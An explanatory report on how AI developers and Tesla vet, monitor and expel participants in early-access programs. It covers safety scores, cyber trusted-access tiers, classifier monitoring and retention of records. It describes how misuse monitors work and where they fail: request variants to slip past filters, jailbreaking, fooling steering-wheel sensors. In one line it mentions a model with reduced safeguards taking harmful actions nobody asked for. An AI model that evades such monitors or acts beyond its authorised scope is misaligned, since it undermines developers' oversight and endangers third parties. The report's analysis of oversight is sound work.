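# How AI developers screen, monitor and expel users in early-access programs, and whether it makes the systems safer

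## What early-access programs are and why developers police their users

In an early-access program, a developer releases an unfinished or risky system to a limited group of people and organisations, called participants, and sets conditions that it can enforce by withdrawing access. Software companies have run closed tests for decades, mostly to find bugs before launch. When the system is a risky AI, participants can also cause harm. An inattentive driver can let a steering error become a crash, and a criminal can use a capable model for a break-in. The developer therefore chooses its participants, monitors what they do and removes some of them.

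### Vehicle betas, model previews and research access

Some of these programs run on public roads. In October 2020, Tesla began letting customers test FSD Beta, a version of its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software, on the condition that they supervise it at all times. Eight days before the launch, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the first users would be a few "expert & careful drivers", but he did not explain how Tesla would choose them (Engadget, *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta releases to some drivers on October 20th*, 2020). Tesla later ranked applicants with an automated Safety Score. The testers had a contractual agreement with the company (Fortune, 2021), but the pedestrians and other drivers around them had not signed one.

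AI laboratories run early-access programs as limited previews of their models. The GPT-3 interface, which OpenAI opened as a private beta in June 2020, let approved customers send text to a large language model and receive its continuation. The DALL·E 2 preview gave 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to an image generator in spring 2022. Both previews have ended, and both systems are weak by present standards. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, off general sale, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead offered it to selected organisations in what its *Project Glasswing* page calls a "gated research preview".

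The practice has since become routine for models of this sort. Anthropic offers the current version of Claude Mythos only to organisations that have passed its verification programs, according to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026 to a small number of approved customers because it feared the model could be misused, as Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. Both companies run trusted-access programs, which give vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from ordinary accounts.

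Research access is for people who want to study the system. OpenAI ran an academic program alongside its GPT-3 beta and reported tens of thousands of applicants for a very limited number of places (OpenAI, 2020). Researchers can also be given deeper access than customers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, suggests that approved researchers could examine a model's internal workings, or could send the developer an analysis tool to run on the model and receive only the results. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, treat auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as a class of user with its own needs at every capability level above the lowest. Red-teamers try to provoke the behaviour that the rules forbid, so monitoring built to catch abusive customers will tend to flag honest researchers too.

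### Why developers control people as well as systems

Shevlane distinguishes controls built into the software from controls in the procedure for getting access to it. In Shevlane's example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and reject anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Vetting can work even when the developer does not know how to build the restriction into the software, though it seems clumsier.

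That happens, for example, with failures that nobody has foreseen. OpenAI said it started GPT-3 in private because it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation. Over the next two years, according to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including some that a filter against propaganda would not have targeted, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

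Tesla also admitted, more bluntly, that it did not know when or how its software would fail. In the release notes for FSD Beta, which Tesla North published in *Tesla 2020.40.8.10 Software Update* (2020), the company warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla was relying on drivers to catch the software's mistakes, so safety depended on which drivers it chose.

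In cybersecurity, a developer may understand what a model can do and still be unable to tell a good use from a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing the code or from someone planning to attack a system that runs it. A filter that checks only the wording must serve both people or refuse both. Mythos Preview made the problem acute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and that the skills that make it useful for defence would also speed up attacks if everyone had them.

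Defenders and attackers do differ in who they are and what they have done before. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) therefore says that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which automated classifiers block requests such as exploit-writing for most accounts, while authenticated security researchers get through under heavier logging. The blocking and the vetting depend on each other. If ordinary users can trick the classifier, vetting achieves little, because people the developer turned away can get the capability anyway. Identity is also only a proxy for intent. A vetted employee can turn dishonest or lose a password, so developers keep monitoring people they have already approved.

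Policing users is of little use unless the developer can revoke their access. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests over a network, so the developer can close an account, slow it down or change the rules for everyone. Shevlane points out that a developer who hands over the model file cannot later revoke it or stop the recipient from passing it on. OpenAI gave this as one reason for hosting GPT-3 instead of publishing it, along with revenue and the size of the models, which few others could have run. *Beyond Release* (2025) lists the inability to monitor downloaded models, or to revoke access to them, among the common motives for keeping systems closed. Safeguards built into a downloaded model can also be removed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open model, for under $200 of computing.

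Cars fall between hosted accounts and downloaded files. A car cannot rely on a connection, so its software has to run on board, and Shevlane considers software on the user's own hardware poorly suited to this kind of control. But Tesla kept a link to its customers' cars, which makes policing their users more like policing hosted accounts. It sent FSD Beta to the cars as a software update and told shareholders, in an earnings report quoted by Tesmanian, that the system would become more robust as the company collected data.

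Even on a hosted service, revoking access stops only future use, so someone who has already obtained a working exploit keeps it.

People disagree about whether a company should hold this power at all. Shevlane acknowledges that under his own proposal, developers with a commercial interest would decide who gets which capability, and few people could hold them to account. He argues that publishing the files would not share out that power, because each user would be free to do as they like but have no say over what others do. He would rather put developers' decisions under standards set by governments or independent bodies. Toh and Jain want regulators to administer access themselves. OpenAI writes that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises objective criteria and automated identity checks, but the criteria are still its own. Governments sometimes step in.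 Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5, an earlier version, for a set of US organisations only after the US government had approved.

### From admission to wider release

In an early-access program, a developer admits users, monitors them, sanctions those who break its rules, and then uses what it saw to decide about wider release. The DALL·E 2 preview went through all four steps in about half a year.

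An admission screen is the test, application or identity check that decides who gets in. OpenAI selected the first 200 trusted users itself, then used a waitlist. Conduct monitoring is the automated or human observation of how participants use the system. OpenAI compared the images that people downloaded or shared with its usage policy, the written rules on what the system may be used for. Software raised a flag, an automated signal that a use may break the rules, and human reviewers decided whether it did. OpenAI's sanction for a confirmed breach was to deactivate the account, according to *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). Other developers act more gradually, first recording strikes (breaches that count towards suspension), then suspending the user temporarily, and finally expelling them permanently.

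OpenAI used what it learned to update its text filters and detection system, and began admitting up to 1,000 people a week, hoping to speed up as its confidence grew. By September 2022, DALL·E had more than 1.5 million users and anyone in the queue could sign up immediately. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI credits the change to safety improvements from real-world use.

When OpenAI dropped the GPT-3 waitlist in November 2021, it cited "progress with safeguards" (OpenAI, 2021), and the following March it explained that it had grown more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Its case rested on its own detection system, not on a claim that misuse was rare, and a developer can judge such a system only by the misuse that has come to light. Tesla moved faster. Less than a year after the first release, Hetzner (2021), in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving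 to Tesla owners this month*, reported that the company might extend the software to all US owners within weeks, while the national road-safety regulator was putting mounting pressure on it to rein the software in.

Developers can release different versions of a model to different users. Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic built the Fable line for broader release, with safeguards that block or limit its work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and keeps the Mythos version for vetted organisations. Developers may also delay a release. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse-detection classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces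 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

### Preventing harm and learning from use

Developers run these programs to prevent harm now and to learn whether a wider release would be safe. Keeping the group small serves both purposes up to a point, because a small group can do less damage than the public and is easier to study. With Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic restricted partners to defensive security work and planned to use what it learned to guide the release of later models.

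The purposes conflict when a participant is risky. Expelling a reckless driver or a would-be fraudster reduces immediate harm, but it also stops the developer from learning how such people use the system, and a general release will reach many of them. Strict admission has the same effect, since the developer never observes the people it turns away. Anthropic could learn a lot about the model's faults and how well it finds bugs from months of use by large companies' security teams, but very little about what a ransomware gang would try.

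OpenAI faced a small version of this conflict with GPT-3, though there it restricted the model's output. Because it feared long propaganda articles, it capped the length of text the model would produce. The cap also kept OpenAI from seeing what customers would do without it. When OpenAI let a small number of customers generate longer texts in a pilot, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and it came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

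Admitting people in batches, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, eases the conflict somewhat. Each batch is a little more like the public than the one before, and the number of users is still small enough to limit the damage. But the developer keeps expelling offenders from every batch, so its evidence about them is always limited.

Money and publicity also affect how long a program stays small, because they give a company a reason to expand it on thin evidence. OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons for selling access to GPT-3. According to Fortune, Tesla's testers advertised the software for free by posting probably thousands of hours of video online.

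### Terms for judging the evidence

Precision is the share of cases flagged by the software that are real breaches. If reviewers find that most flagged cases broke no rule, precision is low, and a developer that expelled users on flags alone would expel mostly innocent users.

Recall is the share of real breaches that the software flags. It is much harder to measure than precision, because nobody has a list of the breaches that went unnoticed.

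The base rate is how common misuse is among all users or uses. When misuse is rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones because it checks so many innocent uses.

A selection effect is an error caused by observing people who differ from those the conclusion is about. If Tesla gives its software to expert and careful drivers and they have few crashes, the low number may reflect the drivers more than the software. Ordinary owners could have more crashes with the same version.

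## Who is let in

Before admitting someone, a developer can check their identity, competence, intended use of the system and past conduct. All of these checks are substitutes for knowing how the person will behave once they have access. Tesla relied on a numerical score of past conduct. OpenAI asked applicants how they planned to use GPT-3. The cybersecurity schemes of 2026 rely mostly on identity and on the standing of the organisation that applies.

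### Tesla's Safety Score

For most of FSD Beta's first year, Tesla chose which drivers received it without explaining how. In September 2021 the company moved to a formula. Musk said that Tesla would use a new button to ask owners for permission to assess their driving, and would admit those with a good record over seven days. Inverse reported that the assessment would use the same calculator as Tesla's car insurance.

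Collisions are so rare that a week of driving almost never contains one. The Safety Score therefore relies on habits that tend to go with collisions. Using data from 6 billion miles driven by its customers' cars, Tesla estimated from five such habits how many collisions a driver would have per million miles. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* still gives the earliest formula for this figure, the predicted collision frequency (PCF):

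PCF = 0.682854 × 1.014495^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^F × 1.317958^D

The letters stand for what the car measured on a given day:

- W is the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles. The car gives one when it is likely to hit something ahead unless the driver acts.
- B is hard braking. Of the time in which the car slows by more than 0.1g, it is the percentage in which it slows by more than 0.3g, or 6.7 mph in one second.
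- T is aggressive turning, the percentage of cornering time (over 0.2g sideways) that the driver spends above 0.4g.
- F is close following. Of the time the driver is less than three seconds behind the car ahead, it is the percentage spent less than one second behind. The car measures this only at 50 mph or more.
- D is 1 if there was a forced disengagement and 0 if there was not.

The terms multiply. A driver with zeros throughout has a PCF of 0.68. Each percentage point of hard braking raises that by 12.7%, and a forced disengagement raises it by 31.8%. A second equation turns the result into a score:

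Safety Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × PCF

Tesla used this version for applicants in the autumn of 2021. *Tesla Applies A Gamification Strategy To Safe Driving* (Crider, 2021), published on 25 September, gives the second equation with the same decimals and lists the same five factors. Tesla's page for the first release, *Safety Score Beta*, also has the same coefficients, except that it converts the one for warnings to kilometres.

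A faultless day gives a score of 100, which corresponds to a predicted 0.68 collisions per million miles. A score of 80 corresponds to 1.57, or 2.3 times as many. Tesla expected most drivers to score 80 or above. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would be predicted to have one collision in about 120 years at a score of 100, and one in about 53 years at a score of 80.

One forced disengagement on an otherwise perfect day raises a driver's PCF to 0.90 and lowers their score to 95. If the driver had instead braked hard for 5% of their braking time, the score would be 87. Braking hard for about 2.3% of that time lowers the score as much as a forced disengagement does. Tailgating takes off at most 1.4 points, unless it also sets off collision warnings. A driver loses that much by spending 60% of their following time less than a second behind the next car, and Tesla doesn't count anything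 above 60%.

These weights are odd for choosing testers, though they may suit an insurer. A tester had to watch the software, notice when it was about to go wrong and take over in time. Only forced disengagement relates to these tasks, and it captures only gross failures, after the driver had received three audible and visual warnings. The formula left out everything else that happened while Autosteer, Tesla's existing steering function, was on and for three seconds afterwards. An applicant who had never used Autosteer could not have a forced disengagement, so they scored as well on this factor as someone who had supervised it attentively for months.

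Patient manual drivers may also be good at supervising the software, and perhaps Tesla was counting on that, but its page includes no evidence for it. Supervisors have to stay alert through long stretches in which the software makes no mistakes, whereas manual driving keeps a person busy. The page also includes no measure of how well the formula predicted collisions.

Averaging further weakened the one relevant factor, forced disengagements. Tesla averaged up to 30 daily scores, weighted by mileage. An applicant who drove the same distance every day for a week, with one forced disengagement and an otherwise perfect record, would have averaged 99.3.

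Applicants could also improve their scores without becoming safer. They knew that Tesla was scoring their driving and roughly how long they had to drive carefully. Tesla scored each car rather than each driver, so a careless driver could get a good score if a careful spouse drove the car. Miles on Autosteer counted in the total but warnings on Autosteer did not, so a driver with ten warnings in 1,000 manual miles could halve the warning rate by adding 1,000 miles on Autosteer. The first version of the score also penalised hard braking at yellow lights, which gave drivers a reason to carry on through the junction. Later versions leave out such braking if the car detects the light.

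### From a perfect score to no score

Tesla initially required a perfect safety score of 100. *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (SlashGear, 2021) reported that about 1,000 owners with that score were due to receive the software at midnight on Friday, 8 October 2021. On 25 October, Tesla lowered the minimum to 99, according to *Tesla FSD V10.3 Is Out For Drivers With Safety Score Of 99* (Nedelea, 2021). An applicant with one forced disengagement in an otherwise perfect week would now have qualified. Tesla had held version 10.3 back over the weekend because of a fault in left turns at traffic lights, which it fixed on Sunday.

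By June 2022 the minimum score had fallen further. Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Finally Lowers FSD Beta Safety Score Requirement*, found no official figure but collected reports from owners who had got in with 95, then 93, and in one case 91. Musk had said that the expansion would depend on how well a new version of the software performed, and in June he said the program included 100,000 cars. In November 2022 he opened it to anyone in North America who had bought the option, which by then cost $15,000, whatever their score.

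The table shows what these scores imply under the 2021 formula.

| Date | Minimum score | Predicted collisions per million miles | Relative to a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2021 | 100 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 25 October 2021 | 99 | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| June 2022, from owners' reports | 95 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| June 2022, from owners' reports | 93 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| June 2022, from one owner's report | 91 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
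| November 2022 | none | no limit | no limit |

A company might reasonably relax its screen as its software improves and needs less careful supervision. The evidence that Tesla's software had improved in this way by November 2022 is weak. InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta* noted that several testers found the latest versions worse than earlier ones in many areas. Tesla also had a strong commercial reason to let in customers, because some had paid for the feature and still could not use it. The changing mix of drivers makes the program's crash figures hard to compare over time.

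Tesla still calculates the score, which can affect what its insurance customers pay, but version 3.0 gives every mile driven with FSD (Supervised), the successor to FSD Beta, a score of 100, according to Tesla's *Safety Score*. A driver who scores 80 when driving manually and lets the software drive half their miles gets a combined score of 90. A forced disengagement still lowers the manual part, but on an otherwise perfect day it now takes off 3.4 points, compared with 4.9 in 2021. Poor supervision does not lower the score unless it leads to a forced disengagement.

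### Reading developers' plans for GPT-3

OpenAI's early customers were mostly developers who wanted to build on GPT-3, so it could ask them what they planned to build. It screened them twice. Developers first waited for an invitation to experiment with the model. Before opening a finished application to the public, they had to submit it for what OpenAI called a production review.

When OpenAI described the interface in 2020, it set out the questions in that review, which were mainly about purpose and design. Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the kind of use proposed, how open-ended the application was, how much harm it could do, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. A chatbot that will discuss anything leaves its users far more room for abuse than a tool that summarises a company's own documents. A reviewer can see that difference from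 a written description, even if both developers are honest.

A reviewer cannot tell from the paperwork whether the developer is telling the truth, will keep to the plan after approval, or has correctly guessed how the public will use the product. OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors over the next two years, which shows that plenty of misuse came to light only after people had access.

Reviewing each application by hand also takes staff time in proportion to the number of applicants. OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021 for developers in supported countries. It continued to review the apps they built, but by late 2022 it had stopped requiring developers to register them and was screening GPT-3 customers almost entirely after admission, through automated and manual monitoring of use.

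### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

In February 2026, OpenAI went back to screening people in advance, but only for some capabilities. Anyone could use its general models with the usual safeguards. Trusted Access for Cyber let people who verified their identity do security work with fewer refusals, and security teams that needed more access could ask to join an invite-only program. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In April, OpenAI added more tiers and said it was expanding Trusted Access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work.

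The program is now part of OpenAI's security product, Daybreak, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on systems, including writing working exploits.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. Under OpenAI's November 2026 instructions, applicants first need a paid plan. They must also register at least two secure ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key, and stop using passwords and codes sent by email or text message. A company called Persona then checks their identity. The check includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks like those at a bank, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Finally, applicants choose the key they will use for Daybreak. OpenAI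 refuses anyone under 18, does not offer the program in every region and may turn down someone who has completed every step.

The identity check ties an account to a real person when they apply. The security key makes it much harder for somebody else to take over the account later, because the secret that unlocks it stays on a physical device and a thief cannot copy it by tricking the owner into typing a password. OpenAI announced in August that individuals would need a key from 1 September, but later gave existing users until 1 October. Neither control prevents account holders from misusing the model themselves.

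OpenAI considers more than identity when an organisation applies. Its overview of the program says that it may ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and planned defensive work, and that it also considers risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion requires a judgement of how useful the applicant is to everyone else, which is difficult to reduce to the objective, automated criteria that OpenAI promised in April. The judgement probably favours large and well-known firms. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Cisco, CrowdStrike and NVIDIA among the first to sign up, and called the participants "already world-renowned" for security leadership. Smaller security companies did receive some of the first grants for using the models.

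Whether OpenAI's models will help a user with the most dangerous work depends almost entirely on whether that user is admitted to Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one exploit, and counted how often they complied. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests for an ordinary user and 2.0% for a Blue user. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about the refusals. Blue users gain more than this test measured, because OpenAI built it from the sort of request that Blue is not meant to unlock.

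OpenAI has therefore made Red harder to enter. In August it said both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By November individuals could no longer apply for Red, though a few had it as an exception. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red, and OpenAI accepts requests for it only from network addresses it has listed in advance. Blue has become less useful. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers need Red for the same benefit on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

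All participants must agree to work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. This condition separates legitimate security testing from unauthorized access, but it is the hardest one for OpenAI to check because the permission is usually in a contract between a security consultant and a client. OpenAI's published steps cover the applicant and the intended kind of work, but they do not include checking permission for each target. A consultant who passes the identity check could still use the model on a system outside the contract, deliberately or by mistake.

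The model could also do this without the consultant intending it. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which the model may take harmful actions nobody asked for. Vetting users does little to prevent such actions. OpenAI therefore advises customers to run the models in isolated environments, specify which systems are in scope, and have a separate automated system review risky actions before they happen.

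Some legitimate defenders fail the screen. If someone remains ineligible after verification, Support cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. OpenAI also says there that it removed access from a number of individual Blue accounts because of a technical fault in verification. It asks the people affected to reapply but does not guarantee approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one of them wrote that they had been using Blue for more than a month when they lost access. They reapplied as Support had told them to, and the system then declared them ineligible. A single complaint cannot establish how common this is, but it does show that an automated check can produce different results for the same person on the same account.

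### Project Glasswing and access for biology

Anthropic was more selective with Mythos, choosing which organisations to invite to Project Glasswing. The program began in April 2026 with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By early June about 200 firms had access, roughly 150 more than at the start, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

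The main qualification was responsibility for software that many other people depend on. A practical argument for this is that a company maintaining an operating system can repair the flaws Mythos finds in it, so each discovery is immediately useful for defence. An independent researcher who found the same flaw would have to persuade the company to act. Large firms also have security teams that can use the model competently, and their lawyers and reputations give them reasons not to misuse it.

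A company's reputation, however, is weak evidence about each employee and contractor who can access the model through it, and outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. The invitation list also leaves out capable people who work alone or for small organisations. Anthropic partly addressed this gap by donating $4 million to open-source security groups, but the donations do not give those groups access to the model. OpenAI's program covers many more of these people, but it also has far more participants to check and monitor.

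Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, and only organisations that have passed its verification programs can use the current version of Mythos. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, the public counterpart to Mythos 5, for everyone else. When users asked Fable 5 certain kinds of question about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passed the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead.

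Biology has fewer schemes of this kind. The closest is trusted access to GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI has expanded to selected partners of the US and allied governments that work on public health and defence against biological threats. Admission depends on an institution's official mission, which is easy to confirm because governments know their own agencies and laboratories. But like membership of Glasswing, that mission is a fact about the institution, not the person using the model. Unlike the cybersecurity program, the expansion included no general route for individuals who pass an identity check.

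### Washington's list

In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use Mythos 5. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, including Americans. It presumably could not quickly tell which of them were foreign, because checking someone's identity or employer does not necessarily establish their nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as a first for US export controls.

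The government was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards, which is called jailbreaking. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies had warned about this. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. It argued that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop essentially all new releases.

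US officials and Anthropic also disagreed about who should have been in the program. Semafor reported that the officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, apparently referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. A telecommunications company fits Anthropic's criterion well because it runs infrastructure that many people depend on, but the government gave more weight to foreign ties. Neither running such infrastructure nor having foreign ties is evidence that anyone at an organisation has misused a model.

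Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". An annex to his letter listed more than 100 of them, all US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The letter also exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, who would otherwise have needed a licence to use the model at work. During that period, an invitation from Anthropic was no longer enough to get access. About 200 firms had been able to use Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month, and those not listed in the annex had to wait, regardless of any checks they had already passed.

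The letter did not mention Fable 5. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was restoring Fable worldwide after the government relaxed the controls, Fortune (2026) reported. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. When Mythos 5 returned, it was still unclear what Anthropic had been required to change, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had reduced the risk of jailbreaks or had mainly decided which users it was comfortable with.

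OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without an export order. At the administration's request, it first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June as a preview for a short list of government-approved partners. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported on 8 July that the general release would follow the next day. The government's screen thus lasted about two weeks. According to Semafor, officials in Europe and other allied countries complained that their access to such models now depended on decisions in Washington.

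## How developers watch what participants do

Screening lets a developer only guess how someone will behave. To learn how they actually behave, the developer has to watch them, and it can never observe everything that matters. Tesla could measure the force a driver put on the steering wheel but not whether the driver was paying attention. An AI laboratory can record every word a user sends to its model, but it usually cannot see what the user does with the answer. The developer therefore has to choose something it can measure and decide which results to flag.

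### Sensors in the car

No car on the market can tell what its driver is thinking (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*), so manufacturers infer attention from behaviour. Tesla first monitored drivers' hands, using sensors in the steering wheel that measure torque, the turning force the driver applies. If the sensors detect none for a while, the car asks the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver keeps ignoring the warnings, the car eventually disengages the driver-assistance system.

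Torque sensors register a hand only when it moves the wheel, so an attentive driver with a light grip may get a warning, while someone who nudges the wheel and keeps reading a text message does not. Mueller and colleagues spent a month filming 14 people who were new to Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. Over time, the drivers looked away from the road more but responded to the warnings faster. The sample is tiny, but the study shows that a driver can get better at satisfying the sensor while paying less attention to the road.

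Many drivers also doubted that the hands-on-wheel check guaranteed safe use. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers, 82% of whom had FSD Beta. Some described drivers fooling the check. The researchers recruited through online Tesla communities, so the interviews cannot establish how common this was.

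A camera facing the driver can check where the driver is looking, which is closer to what Tesla needs to know. The Model 3 cars that Mueller and colleagues studied had one, but Tesla did not add it to Autopilot's attention checks until later. Even a camera cannot detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

Tesla also collected data to judge participants over a longer period. Nordhoff and colleagues reprint the email in which Tesla told participants that the car would share "VIN-associated vehicle driving data" to confirm that they were still eligible for FSD Beta. Because the data was tied to the vehicle identification number (VIN), Tesla could link weeks of driving to one car and its owner. The email did not define eligibility or specify which data the car would share. Anyone who objected could write to an address to leave the program.

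The torque check worked within seconds but did not use the driver's history, whereas the uploaded data could reveal a habit. Like the Safety Score, however, the data were tied to the car rather than the driver, so an owner could in principle lose access because of how a relative drove.

### One request, from classifier to decision

AI laboratories also combine an instant check with a slower one. Suppose a participant gives a model the source code of a web server and asks for a working exploit. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes what can happen next.

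Anthropic can check a conversation and intervene as it happens without knowing who the user is. It uses classifiers, which are Claude models that it has prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of breach. Several can run at once, and one that looks for malicious code would probably flag this request. Anthropic can then add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that guides the model, to steer the reply away from anything harmful. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether.

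Developers deliberately relax this step for vetted participants, such as Daybreak Red customers. Flags may still be useful as a record, but the developer can no longer block everything that is flagged and has to rely more on later steps.

Next, Anthropic looks at the account as a whole. Its classifiers process trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than people could read, so for potentially harmful cyber work it uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. An exploit for one web server may be part of a routine test, but an investigator would want to examine an account whose summaries show exploits for the servers of a dozen unrelated companies in the same week.

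The investigators also compare accounts with typical usage, looking for signs such as a sudden spike in activity, and check their findings against outside reports. They watch hacker forums and social media too, because classifiers tend to find the kinds of misuse they were built to find. Anthropic uses a separate tool that groups conversations into broad topics to measure how people use Claude while keeping individual conversations private.

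A person may then read the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read conversations with its most capable models by default. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers may get access to it, and the system records each viewing in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic can then warn the user, or suspend or terminate the account.

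Human reviewers can hardly make every decision to ban an account. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, or about 63,000 a day. That figure covers its services in general and every type of breach, including use from regions it does not support. But in a program with a few hundred organisations, people could realistically review every serious case.

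### How long the laboratories keep the records

A developer can review an account's past conversations only if it has kept them. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for customers who use its models through its API. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI stores them for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people.

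Anthropic normally deletes such data within 30 days as well. But if its classifiers flag a chat as a breach, it keeps the content for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. *How long do you store my data?* gives the same periods for consumers. An automated flag is enough for the longer periods to apply, so a false alarm can lead Anthropic to keep a law-abiding security researcher's work for up to two years. Anthropic may also use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training, according to a copy of its privacy policy on ConductAtlas.

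Anthropic stores prompts to its Mythos and Fable models, and the models' responses, for at least 30 days. Its *Covered Models* lists every version of both since June 2026 as posing an elevated risk if misused. Businesses with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic normally does not store this data, had to accept storage to use the new models.

### Why one request is rarely enough

Anthropic made this unpopular demand because it thought it could not detect serious misuse by looking at one request at a time. Some attacks are visible only through repetition, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a request hoping one gets through. Others are made up of steps that look harmless separately. OpenAI makes the same point in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, describing requests that each look like ordinary research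 but together suggest an attempted cyberattack.

In security work, even a request for help with an attack may be legitimate. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists writing exploits, analysing malware and attacking systems to test them among the legitimate tasks for which defenders need specialised access. OpenAI treats the same work as abuse if the user intends harm, lacks permission or exceeds it, and a classifier that reads only the request cannot check any of these.

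Looking at many of a user's requests helps developers tell attackers from defenders, but less than one might hope, because the requests are not independent. Suppose attackers are twice as likely as defenders to send a certain kind of request. One such request only doubles the odds that the user is an attacker. Ten would multiply those odds by about a thousand if they were independent. But a consultant hired to break into a company's network may send the same ten requests as a criminal, in the same order, because the work is the same.

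Patterns are more useful when legitimate work would not explain them, such as when activity on an account suddenly stops resembling its owner's. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that anomalous activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour", according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. A longer record can also clear someone. A request to attack a program looks much less alarming if the engineer making it has spent a month repairing that program.

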